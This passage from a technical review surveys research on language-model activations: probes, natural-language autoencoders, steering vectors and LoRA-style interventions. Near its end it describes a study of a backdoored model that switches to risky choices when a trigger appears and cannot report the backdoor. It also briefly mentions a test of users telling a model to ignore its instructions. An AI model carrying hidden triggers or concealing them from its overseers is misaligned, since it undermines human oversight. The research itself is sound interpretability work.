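The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data, and one of the algorithms tested on a smaller network stayed at about 50 per cent. The theorem also doesn't show that real representations are linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some properties that no efficient probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict noticeably better than chance.

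### Readouts in plain language

All these detectors need a concept chosen in advance. A natural language autoencoder instead turns an activation into a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

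|h − reconstruction(z)|²,

so the verbaliser earns a reward for descriptions from which its partner can rebuild the activation. The finished systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Such a readout may pick up nonlinearly stored information that a linear probe would miss. But it is far more open to the objection about powerful probes, since a whole language model could infer things that the activation does not contain. The verbaliser might also reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and comment on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When the three versions processed the same text, one verbaliser gave a different answer for each, so it must have used information from the activations that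 was not in the text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. As with probes, reading more layers helped. A verbaliser that read 28 layers was better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected in early layers. But longer training made some results worse, including those on historical periods, even as the reconstructions improved.

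The descriptions take a lot of compute to produce, at about 500 generated tokens for each activation, and they contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Training begins with another model's guesses about what an activation might contain, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced those guesses with implausible ones. The resulting system reconstructed activations almost as accurately as the others, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

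## What can adding one vector change, and when does it fail?

Steering changes activations by adding αv to the residual stream while the model runs, whereas the detectors in the last section only read them. The addition is the same for every prompt, but its effect varies because the later layers are nonlinear.

### The same push on every input

Since later blocks only add to the residual stream, the steering vector travels all the way to the end of the model. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the vector that arrives at the output layer as

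h + αv + R(α),

where h is the activation before steering and R(α) is everything that the later blocks add. Unlike αv, R(α) differs between prompts, because each later block reacts to the combination of the steering vector and whatever else is in the activation.

If the later blocks were linear, steering would change any reading w · h by α(w · v), whatever the prompt. The truth-and-negation example shows how badly this prediction can fail when they are nonlinear. Suppose a later layer computes whether a sentence is false as a + b − 2ab, where a is 1 if the core claim is false, b is 1 if the sentence is negated, and each is 0 otherwise. A steering vector that adds 1 to a then raises the result from 0 to 1 for "Paris is in France" but lowers it from 1 to 0 for "Paris is not in France".

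### What strength does

A small α may have no visible effect, while a large one can reduce the output to gibberish. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the range in between with a simplified model that has no later blocks, so that the score of each possible next token is a linear function of the activation. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in the examples with the concept, minus its average log-probability in the examples without it. Steering with the difference of means then changes the probability of z from p(z) to

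p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z)).

Suppose the concept is joy and the model is choosing between "table", "happy" and "ecstatic", for which M is 0, 2 and 3.

| Strength α | table | happy | ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 14% | 86% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The probability of "happy" rises until the strength α reaches about 1.7, then falls, even though it is a joyful word. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the current predictions, and that average keeps rising with α. Eventually, almost all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest M. The strength at which a token peaks also depends on the starting probabilities, so the best strength differs from prompt to prompt.

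Steering also has a cost on ordinary text. For small α, the model's average prediction error increases by

½ · (variance of M) · α²,

where the variance is taken over the model's own next-token predictions and averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage. The formula has no term proportional to α, because the theory assumes that the unsteered model already predicts its training data perfectly, so no direction can improve it.

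These theorems also assume that each context contains only one concept and that each concept is a fixed set of tokens, which isn't true of real text. But the predictions mostly held in the eleven language models the researchers tested. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell, and the share of responses that showed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

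At very large strengths, real models stop responding to the prompt. Each block rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so R(α) stays bounded while αv keeps growing, and the output ends up depending only on v. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens for "evil" included "horrifying" and "murderous", and those for "lying" included "thieves" and "truth". The second list is mostly words about lying, so a vector at high strength may make a model use a concept's vocabulary without making it behave accordingly.

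### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to a unit direction v. Adding 10v increases its length to 14.1 and turns it 45 degrees toward v, giving a cosine similarity to v of 0.71. A perpendicular activation of length 20 would turn only 27 degrees, giving a similarity of 0.45. The same value of α can therefore turn activations by different angles at different tokens.

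Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the change in angle or the change in length matters. They first trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes did about as well when every activation was rescaled to length 1 but were close to chance when given only the length, so the information about these concepts is in the angle.

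Rotating an activation towards v while keeping its length fixed often made the text much worse when Aparin and Gaintseva aimed for a cosine similarity of 0.7 between the two. Letting the activation grow by 20 per cent gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of prediction error, in every test at this setting. Across the experiments, modest increases in length cut perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the concept.

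They suggest that the more an activation of fixed length points along v, the less room it has for other information. The geometry supports this. If the original activation is perpendicular to v, rotating it to a cosine similarity of 0.7 with v shrinks the rest of it to 71 per cent of its former size. Also making the activation 20 per cent longer raises this to 86 per cent. Plain addition to the same similarity leaves the rest at full size and makes the activation 40 per cent longer. It is therefore less crude than it looks, provided that one chooses α separately for each token.

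### How often the effect reverses

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect of steering varies between inputs. They used 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. For example, an honesty question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer. For each dataset, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 examples at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then added the vector on 500 other questions and recorded how the score of the answer matching the behaviour or attitude changed relative to that of the other answer.

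On average across all the datasets, steering moved the model in the intended direction, but in about a third of cases it moved the model towards the wrong answer. This matches an earlier result on the same datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). The share ranged from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst, which is about what a vector with no systematic effect would produce. This measure counts even a tiny shift towards the wrong answer, so the share of answers that actually changed for the worse may be far below a third.

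More training data would probably not have helped. When Braun and colleagues drew different samples of 200 to 500 examples from the same dataset, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99. Changing the format of the training prompts changed the direction much more, with similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but the vectors performed about equally well on average. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others.

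Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering would work. The first was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction, where each difference is the activation with the desired answer minus the activation with the other answer. If these differences all had length 1 and an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, their mean would have a length of about 0.5, and a typical difference would be 60 degrees away from it. The second was how well the activations with the desired answer separated from those with the other answer along the steering vector, measured as the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their spread. In datasets that were easy to steer, the groups did not overlap.

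*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis that extends this work, concludes that a constant shift is too simple a tool for behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. The evidence fits this conclusion, but it also fits other explanations. A dataset may group several behaviours that each have a good direction of their own, or the model may represent the behaviour at a layer other than 13.

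Answers to two-choice questions may also poorly predict what a steered model will do. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering vectors while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed tasks that involved taking risks. Largely separate directions controlled the questionnaire answers and the behavior on the tasks. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore do little to make it act cautiously.

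### Hard to steer or hard to find?

Braun and colleagues used one layer for all 36 datasets and, in most experiments, one strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that such tests don't separate bad vectors from bad choices of layer and strength. ("Rank-1" means that the intervention uses a single direction.) They think that a useful vector often exists, and that the main difficulty is the amount of searching needed to find a layer and strength at which it works.

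The study covered 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. For each concept and layer, the vector was the average of 500 activation differences, from five pairs of contrasting instructions each applied to 100 questions. A search program then tried 50 combinations of layer and strength, and another language model judged the results. Adding the vector worked over a wide range of settings for some concepts, but for others it worked only in a narrow range that a fixed layer and strength could easily miss.

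The activations can help narrow the search for a layer to steer. At each layer, Robertson and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between the 500 differences, using activations from the last token of the prompt. Layers with higher similarity were more likely to be good places to steer. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest similarity reduced the average number of trials needed to come within 5 per cent of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. The final results were about as good as those from a full search, although they were noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

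To explain why some concepts remained difficult, they define granularity as

average cosine between differences for the same question ÷ average cosine between all differences.

If the differences have a similarity of 0.8 within a question but only 0.2 overall, granularity is 4. The five pairs of instructions then give similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes from question to question, so a single average mixes different directions. A value near 1 means the direction stays roughly the same across questions.

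Concepts with higher granularity took longer to steer, and the best results found for them were worse. The correlation between granularity and the best result was −0.46, so granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that result. This limits the paper's argument, because if the only problem were how long the search takes, a long enough search would do equally well on every concept. Robertson and colleagues also score each setting by its overall performance, so their results don't show how many individual prompts still move the wrong way at the best layer and strength.

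### Can the output layer use it?

Agreement between training differences is one way to choose a layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes another that requires no training. It applies the model's own output layer to the activation at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there, and counts how often the top token is the correct answer. Interpretability researchers call this the logit lens. Billa then trained a small neural network to adjust the activation first, and counted again. The two accuracies divide concepts into three groups:

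- Both are low. The layer doesn't yet contain the answer, and no steering method should work there.
- Only the accuracy with the small network is high. The answer is present, but not in a form that the output layer can read. The difference of means fails, though a more complicated method might succeed.
- The accuracy without the network is high. Adding the difference of means should work.

Billa measured how much steering raised the probability of the target answer in 24 families of questions with two possible answers each. The logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For questions about continents, that accuracy was about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama-8B. For questions about whether a number is odd or even, the accuracy was below 0.05 and steering typically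 raised the probability by less than 0.01.

The choice of layer mattered just as much. Many researchers steer at the middle layer by default, but for facts and simple sums in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, steering worked only in late layers. At layer 15, steering had no effect and the logit lens recovered none of the answers, although the small network could recover over 70 per cent of them. For refusal in a small Llama model, however, the middle layer was a good choice.

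Billa describes the middle group as nonlinearly encoded, but the test doesn't establish that. The logit lens applies only one linear readout, the one the model uses at the end. A separately trained linear probe might still find the answer. Hernandez and colleagues, for instance, could map countries to capitals linearly from the middle layers of GPT-J. The accuracy with the network is also hard to interpret, because a trained network can compute an answer itself. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", it already recovered most of the answers at layer 1, where the model has hardly begun to process the text.

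The high correlations are partly to be expected. Near the end of a model, steering does little more than add the vector's own readout to the token scores, so if the output layer can already decode a concept's vector into the right token, adding that vector will raise the token's score. The method should help with choosing between layers when the target is a single word, but it's less clear what it can predict about behaviours such as sycophancy, which don't correspond to any one token.

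### A cylinder around each prompt

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why a vector that works on average still fails on some prompts. It keeps the assumption that concepts are directions but lets the directions overlap, as in superposition.

The ideal change for a prompt is the activation of a fluent answer that expresses the concept minus the activation of the original answer. This change forms the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector, which is an average over many prompts, has one part along the axis and another perpendicular to it. The part along the axis moves the answer towards the concept, while the perpendicular part can help or hinder, depending on its direction. Gao and colleagues call the helpful range of directions a sensitive sector, and define it as the range where the target concept contributes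 more to the perpendicular part than all other concepts together.

Two vectors can therefore be equally close to the ideal change but have different effects. If the axis is (1, 0), the vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have a cosine similarity of 0.89 to it, but their perpendicular parts point in opposite directions, and perhaps only one of them lies in the sensitive sector.

Gao and colleagues prove that one can't reliably infer the sector from the steering vector and the ideal change alone, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. For example, in a plane with concept directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the difference (1, 1) could be one unit each of the first two concepts or √2 units of the third.

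*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) tested its account on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. Gradually removing the perpendicular part of a steering vector made the concept appear only at higher strengths, but also kept the text coherent for longer. Prompts with more similar ideal changes did not start to show the concept at more similar strengths (the correlation across pairs of prompts was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero). In an example from Gao's slides, a user asks for help with a crossword while the model is steered towards C and C++ syntax. Depending on the sector, the model started to explain data types or carried on giving crossword tips.

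The experiments are good evidence that the perpendicular part matters and that it trades speed against stability, but they are weaker evidence for the cylinder itself. To map it, the researchers optimised a set of vectors for each prompt and took the three directions along which the set varied most as the axis and the plane. Any such set has three leading directions, so finding them does not show that there is a cylinder. We would also expect a correlation near zero if something else made the outcomes irregular, such as later layers responding differently to each prompt, as in the example with "not". The proof covers only predictions from the two vectors, so it might still be possible to predict the model's response from the prompt's full activation.

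### One vector, four tasks

The studies so far test whether a vector has the intended effect. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that a vector with the intended effect at one strength may do something unrelated at another. Hewitt used gradient descent to find the vectors, rather than averaging activations. The training adjusted each vector to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty that limited how much the model's predictions changed.

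In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steered the model towards only one of four tasks, a different one for each strength. One task was to write with negative sentiment, for example when describing a weekly visit to the corner shop.

This contradicts the second of Olah's two properties, that scaling a vector changes the intensity of the concept it represents. If v stood for negative sentiment, lengthening it should produce more negative text. Instead, changing its length produced a different kind of behaviour.

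In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, which each steered for a different task. Adding both steered for a third, unrelated task. According to the first of Olah's properties, composition as addition, v₁ + v₂ should have combined the first two behaviours.

Hewitt takes the results as evidence that the model processes these directions in a highly nonlinear way. That is likely, but neither result requires it. Suppose the model produces the behaviour with the highest score, and v₁ and v₂ each add fixed amounts to the scores.

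| Vector added | Ordinary reply | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| v₁ | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| v₂ | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each vector adds 2 to the score for its own task and 2 to the score for task 3. Neither vector alone gives task 3 the highest score, but their sum does. The scores in this example are linear, and only the choice of the highest one is nonlinear. The single vector applied at several strengths could work the same way, just as "happy" gave way to "ecstatic" along one direction. But this explanation requires the tasks to compete. A reply can be negative in tone and still do something else, so choosing the highest score probably can't explain everything Hewitt found.

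The most obvious objection is that these vectors are artificial. A vector in a large model has thousands of adjustable entries, and Hewitt adjusted them until the vector met the four requirements. The result shows how the later layers respond to unusual inputs, but Olah's properties describe how a model represents its own features. A model may never write anything like Hewitt's vectors into its residual stream.

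Hewitt rejects the objection that vectors found by gradient descent are unnatural. Averages of activations are also odd objects in a high-dimensional space, and there is no agreed test of which vectors are natural. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better than differences of means and damage the text less. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" in a way that rules out the counterexamples, and allows that this may be possible.

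Nobody seems to have published a direct reply yet, but other papers offer evidence for each side. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts, made with four different methods, into features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. This supports Hewitt's view that an effective steering vector need not be the model's own representation of the concept, although the autoencoders may have learned the wrong features. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors optimised by gradient descent on a single training example could control safety-relevant behaviours beyond that example.

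The best evidence for a meaningful difference comes from vectors that models write themselves. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that these vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do. So it seems possible to steer with vectors that usually have a coherent meaning. But we can't infer from either finding what happens when someone adds two of these vectors together or makes one several times longer than the model would, which are the operations in Hewitt's experiments.

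Until someone runs that test, the objection can be used to defend Olah's claim about a model's own features, but not to show that any particular steering vector is reliable. Researchers who have tested a vector at one strength need to test it again before relying on it at another strength or in combination with another vector.

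## What does training the weights add to a steering vector?

A steering vector adds the same amount to every activation. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the change it makes to an activation can depend on that activation. Several methods fall between these two, and they are easiest to compare when each is written as a term added to the same output.

### From a fixed push to new weights

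A weight matrix W turns an activation h into an output Wh. Each intervention in the table adds something to that output. The last column gives the number of values to learn if W is 4,096 × 4,096.

| Intervention | What it adds to Wh | Values to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | v | 4,096 |
| Gated vector | max(0, w · h + b) v | 8,193 |
| Rank-one weight change | (w · h) v | 8,192 |
| LoRA of rank 8 | (w₁ · h) v₁ + … + (w₈ · h) v₈ | 65,536 |
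| Full fine-tuning of W | (ΔW) h, for any matrix ΔW | 16.8 million |

A rank-one change replaces W with W + vwᵀ, where vwᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢwⱼ. The changed layer takes the dot product of w with its input, multiplies v by the result, and adds this to its original output. LoRA learns several such pairs of vectors. Merging them into W after training lets the model run at its original speed.

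Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for how harmful a request is and one for refusal, and the model refuses when the second reaches 1. A harmful request has the activation (1, 0), a harmless one has (0, 0), and W leaves both unchanged. Adding the constant vector (0, 1) gives (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the model refuses both requests. A rank-one change to W with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) gives (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the model refuses only the harmful request. The rank-one change would also push a request with a harm coordinate of −1 away from refusal, which a gated vector would not do.

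A weight change can also add a constant vector. Some layers add a fixed vector, called a bias, to their output, and adding v to the bias has the same effect as steering with v at that point. A rank-one change can do this too if some coordinate is constant. For example, if every activation had a third coordinate equal to 1, a rank-one change whose w is 1 in that coordinate and 0 in the others would add the same v for every input.

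A higher rank lets the push point in more directions, but the push is still linear in the input. In the truth-and-negation example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) stand for true sentences and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for false ones. Whatever ΔW is, its push on (1, 1) equals its push on (1, 0) plus its push on (0, 1). If it doesn't move the true sentences, its pushes on the two false ones must cancel, so it can't move both in the same direction. Fine-tuning can overcome this limit by changing matrices on both sides of a nonlinearity.

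Full fine-tuning is also hard to undo, whereas one can simply switch off a steering vector, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations*.

### Good at detecting, poor at steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these methods on the same concepts. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model served as negative examples.

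In the detection task, each method scored about 72 new passages per concept. Some were deliberately misleading because they used a concept-related word in a different sense.

In the steering task, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its response. A language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then measured the score at that strength on five others.

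| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

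LoReFT learns a low-rank, input-dependent change to the activations. ReFT-r1 learns a single vector for both detection and steering, and steers by adding it as a constant. For detection, prompting means asking a language model to rate the text, and for steering, it means putting a written instruction before the user's request.

The three best detectors all use a single direction, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Word counts did almost as well, so vocabulary alone is enough for much of the task. But the linear methods had a larger advantage when the researchers added 3,600 negative examples, which left about 1 per cent of the examples positive. The difference of means then had an F1 of 0.71 to 0.79, depending on the layer, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for word counts.

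The linear probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but almost the worst for steering, which fits the earlier distinction between the direction for reading a concept and the direction for changing it. The difference of means steered better than the probe, but still far worse than prompting or fine-tuning.

Prompting's lead came mostly from the larger model, Gemma-2-9B. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.698, LoReFT 0.701 and ReFT-r1 0.633. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.075, LoReFT 0.777 and ReFT-r1 0.630.

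The benchmark's choice of concepts limits what we can learn from it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the concepts are often very specific and not organised by domain, and Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the labels favour individual words over abstract ideas. Working a topic into an answer may be very different from making a model more honest. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also disputes the poor result for sparse autoencoders, stating in its full title that they can outperform simple baselines.

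### The same push, better trained

A constant vector can do much better on this benchmark if one finds it in a different way. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a training method called RePS. Each training example has an instruction x, an ordinary response y and a response y_c that contains the concept. With the vector added, training increases

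Δ⁺ = β · (log p(y_c | x) / length of y_c) − (log p(y | x) / length of y),

where β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds y_c less likely than y. Training also does the reverse. It removes any positive component along the vector from the activations and then favours the ordinary response. The vector therefore has to work both for adding a concept and for suppressing it. The strength varies at random during training, which made training much more stable.

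In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) instead trained vectors to imitate prompting. They ran the same response through the model with and without a steering instruction, and trained the intervention to turn the activations without the instruction into those with it. The table shows results for the layer-20 concepts in Gemma-2-9B.

| Intervention | How the researchers found it | Steering score |
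|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer | difference of means | 0.322 |
| Constant vector, one layer | ReFT-r1 | 0.630 |
| Constant vector, one layer | likelihood of the desired response, with varying strength | 0.788 |
| Constant vector, one layer | RePS | 0.892 |
| Constant vector, one layer | imitating prompting | 0.903 |
| LoRA of rank 4, four layers | RePS | 0.631 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | imitating prompting | 1.053 |
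| Gated vectors, every layer | imitating prompting | 1.120 |
| Prompting | written by a language model | 1.075 |

The first five rows use the same kind of intervention, yet the score nearly triples. Much of the original gap therefore came from the method for finding the vector rather than from the limits of adding a constant vector. The gated vectors scored slightly higher than prompting. The prompting score appears reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) measured 1.079 with its own steering prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, gated vectors beat prompting by more, 0.871 to 0.731, but their answers were noticeably less relevant to the instructions.

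LoRA can express more than a single vector, but it scored lower. It also scored lower in the larger Gemma-3 models. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the RePS vector scored 1.269 and LoRA 0.982, while prompting still scored highest at 1.547. These results don't show that a constant vector is better in principle, because the methods learned from only 72 pairs of responses per concept, and Wu, Yu and colleagues note that a more thorough search over training settings might have helped LoRA.

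Vectors have an advantage when users try to override an instruction. In a test with 20 rules, users told Gemma-3-27B to ignore its instructions. A RePS vector scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for an instruction placed before the user's message. The vector did worse than an instruction in a separate test, where a language model rewrote requests to draw out a concept that Gemma was supposed to avoid. Suppressing the concept with the vector scored 1.031, while telling Gemma to avoid it scored 1.258.

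### Pushing only where it helps

Prompting does not push every token equally. When Heyman and Vandeputte compared activations with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, they found large differences at some tokens and almost none at others. A constant vector can't reproduce this pattern at the layer where one adds it. They therefore used the gated vector from the first table, which changes an activation to

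h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v.

The gate made a large difference for instructions about response format. Without any instruction, four models met the format requirement 7 to 12 per cent of the time. A constant vector at one layer raised this to only 11 to 19 per cent, a gated vector to 55 to 66 per cent, and a written instruction to 62 to 86 per cent. Presumably the gate helps because meeting a format requirement depends on steering the model at particular moments, such as the start of a new section. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the constant vector, because the researchers fixed the overall strength instead of tuning it.

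Steering at every layer made the gate matter less for personality traits. The methods were compared in Llama-3.1-8B at the strength where the text was as coherent as with prompting. With steering at one layer, the trained constant vector scored 50 out of 100 for the presence of the trait, and the gated vector scored 75. With steering at every layer, they scored 91 and 96, and prompting scored 96. Later layers seem to redistribute the constant vector's effect to the appropriate tokens.

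A gate of this kind opens on one side of a flat boundary, so it has the same limits as a linear probe. It could not open for both false sentences in the truth example while staying closed for both true ones. A nonlinear classifier can supply a more flexible rule. K-Steering, a method by Oozeer and colleagues, trains such a classifier on activations and moves each activation along the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest:

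h → h + α ∇F(h).

When F is a linear probe, its gradient is w everywhere, so the method just adds a constant vector. With a nonlinear F, the direction depends on the activation. In the truth example, the score for falsehood is F = a + b − 2ab, and its gradient is (1 − 2b, 1 − 2a). The first entry is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. Changing only a, in the direction given by this entry, raises a for "Paris is in France" and lowers it for "Paris is not in Spain", which makes both sentences false. Adding a constant to a could not do this, because it would move a in the same direction for both sentences.

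Following the whole gradient can still fail. At (0, 0) the gradient points along (1, 1), and following it leads to (½, ½), where the gradient is zero and the falsehood score is only ½. A classifier's score may also rise because the activation has moved outside the range of the classifier's training data, rather than because the model's behaviour has changed. Heyman and Vandeputte add that methods with a new vector for every query are harder to interpret.

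There is some evidence that a gradient can steer longer texts better than a fixed vector. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered responses towards six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. For "understand", its gradient method scored 0.950 on AxBench's scale, and a difference-of-means method scored 0.752. No method scored above 0.51 for "remember", which required the model to stop elaborating.

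### The gated vectors already in the model

A language model contains a large supply of gated vectors before anyone steers it. In Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron in a feed-forward block adds

φ(g · h) · (u · h) · v

to the residual stream, where g, u and v are fixed after training and φ is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The reading g · h decides whether the neuron is active, and u · h sets the amount and sign of the push. Each layer has 14,336 such neurons. Shone and Dunlap, whose steering results came up in the last section, therefore describe a neuron as a context-gated steering vector.

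The condition that activates a neuron can be much stranger than the vector it adds. One neuron in layer 28 promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated topics, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both.

This may help explain why researchers have started to find neurons easier to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) found that one can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for explaining a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features.

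Using existing neurons requires no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### When fine-tuning learns one vector

Fine-tuning can change a model in far more ways than a steering vector can, but it doesn't always. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning that generalises surprisingly far. For example, a model that learns to pick the riskier of two options, though neither is labelled as risky, may later describe itself as a risk-taker. A model that learns the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may be able to name the city.

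The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA of rank 64. For choices about risk, changing one layer worked as well as changing all of them. They then recorded the vector that the single-layer LoRA added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly every pair of tokens, the absolute cosine similarity was close to 1, which means the added vectors lay almost entirely along a single direction, although rank 64 allowed up to 64 independent ones.

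Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, and its absolute value doesn't depend on sign, so this result alone can't distinguish a constant vector from a rank-one change whose strength varies between tokens. A better test is to replace the LoRA with a constant vector. When the task was to learn an unnamed function such as 3x + 2, vectors extracted from the LoRA worked in early layers, though less reliably than the LoRA. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA at identifying the city or function and at describing the model's attitude to risk.

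For cities and functions, however, the researchers added the vector only at the codename's tokens. They therefore specified by hand where it applied, and adding it at every token might not have worked.

Their most surprising result concerns a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a trigger appears in the prompt. On new examples of the same kind, the model almost always chose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one when it was absent, even though the researchers always added the same vector at the last token.

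This seems to contradict the example with harmful and harmless requests, where a constant vector treated both alike. But that example had no later layers. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, so adding v can change the query in a way that makes it match the trigger's key:

new attention score = old score + (Qv) · k,

where Q is the matrix that produces queries and k is the trigger's key. (The formula leaves out the rescaling between layers.) If the trigger is absent, there is no such key to match. When Wang, Engels and colleagues restored the original queries at the last token, the backdoor stopped working, which supports this explanation. The model could not report that it had a backdoor, but neither could the one fine-tuned with LoRA.

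Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents concepts such as risk, and that LoRA and steering vectors both learn to activate them. The vector that LoRA learned for safe choices had high output scores for "cautious" and "lowering", though also for "clarinet". Shone and Dunlap likewise found, in one of their case studies, that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. But the learned vector is not unique, since training on the same function with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity. Each of these tasks also teaches a single concept, so the results provide little evidence about fine-tuning that teaches many skills at once.

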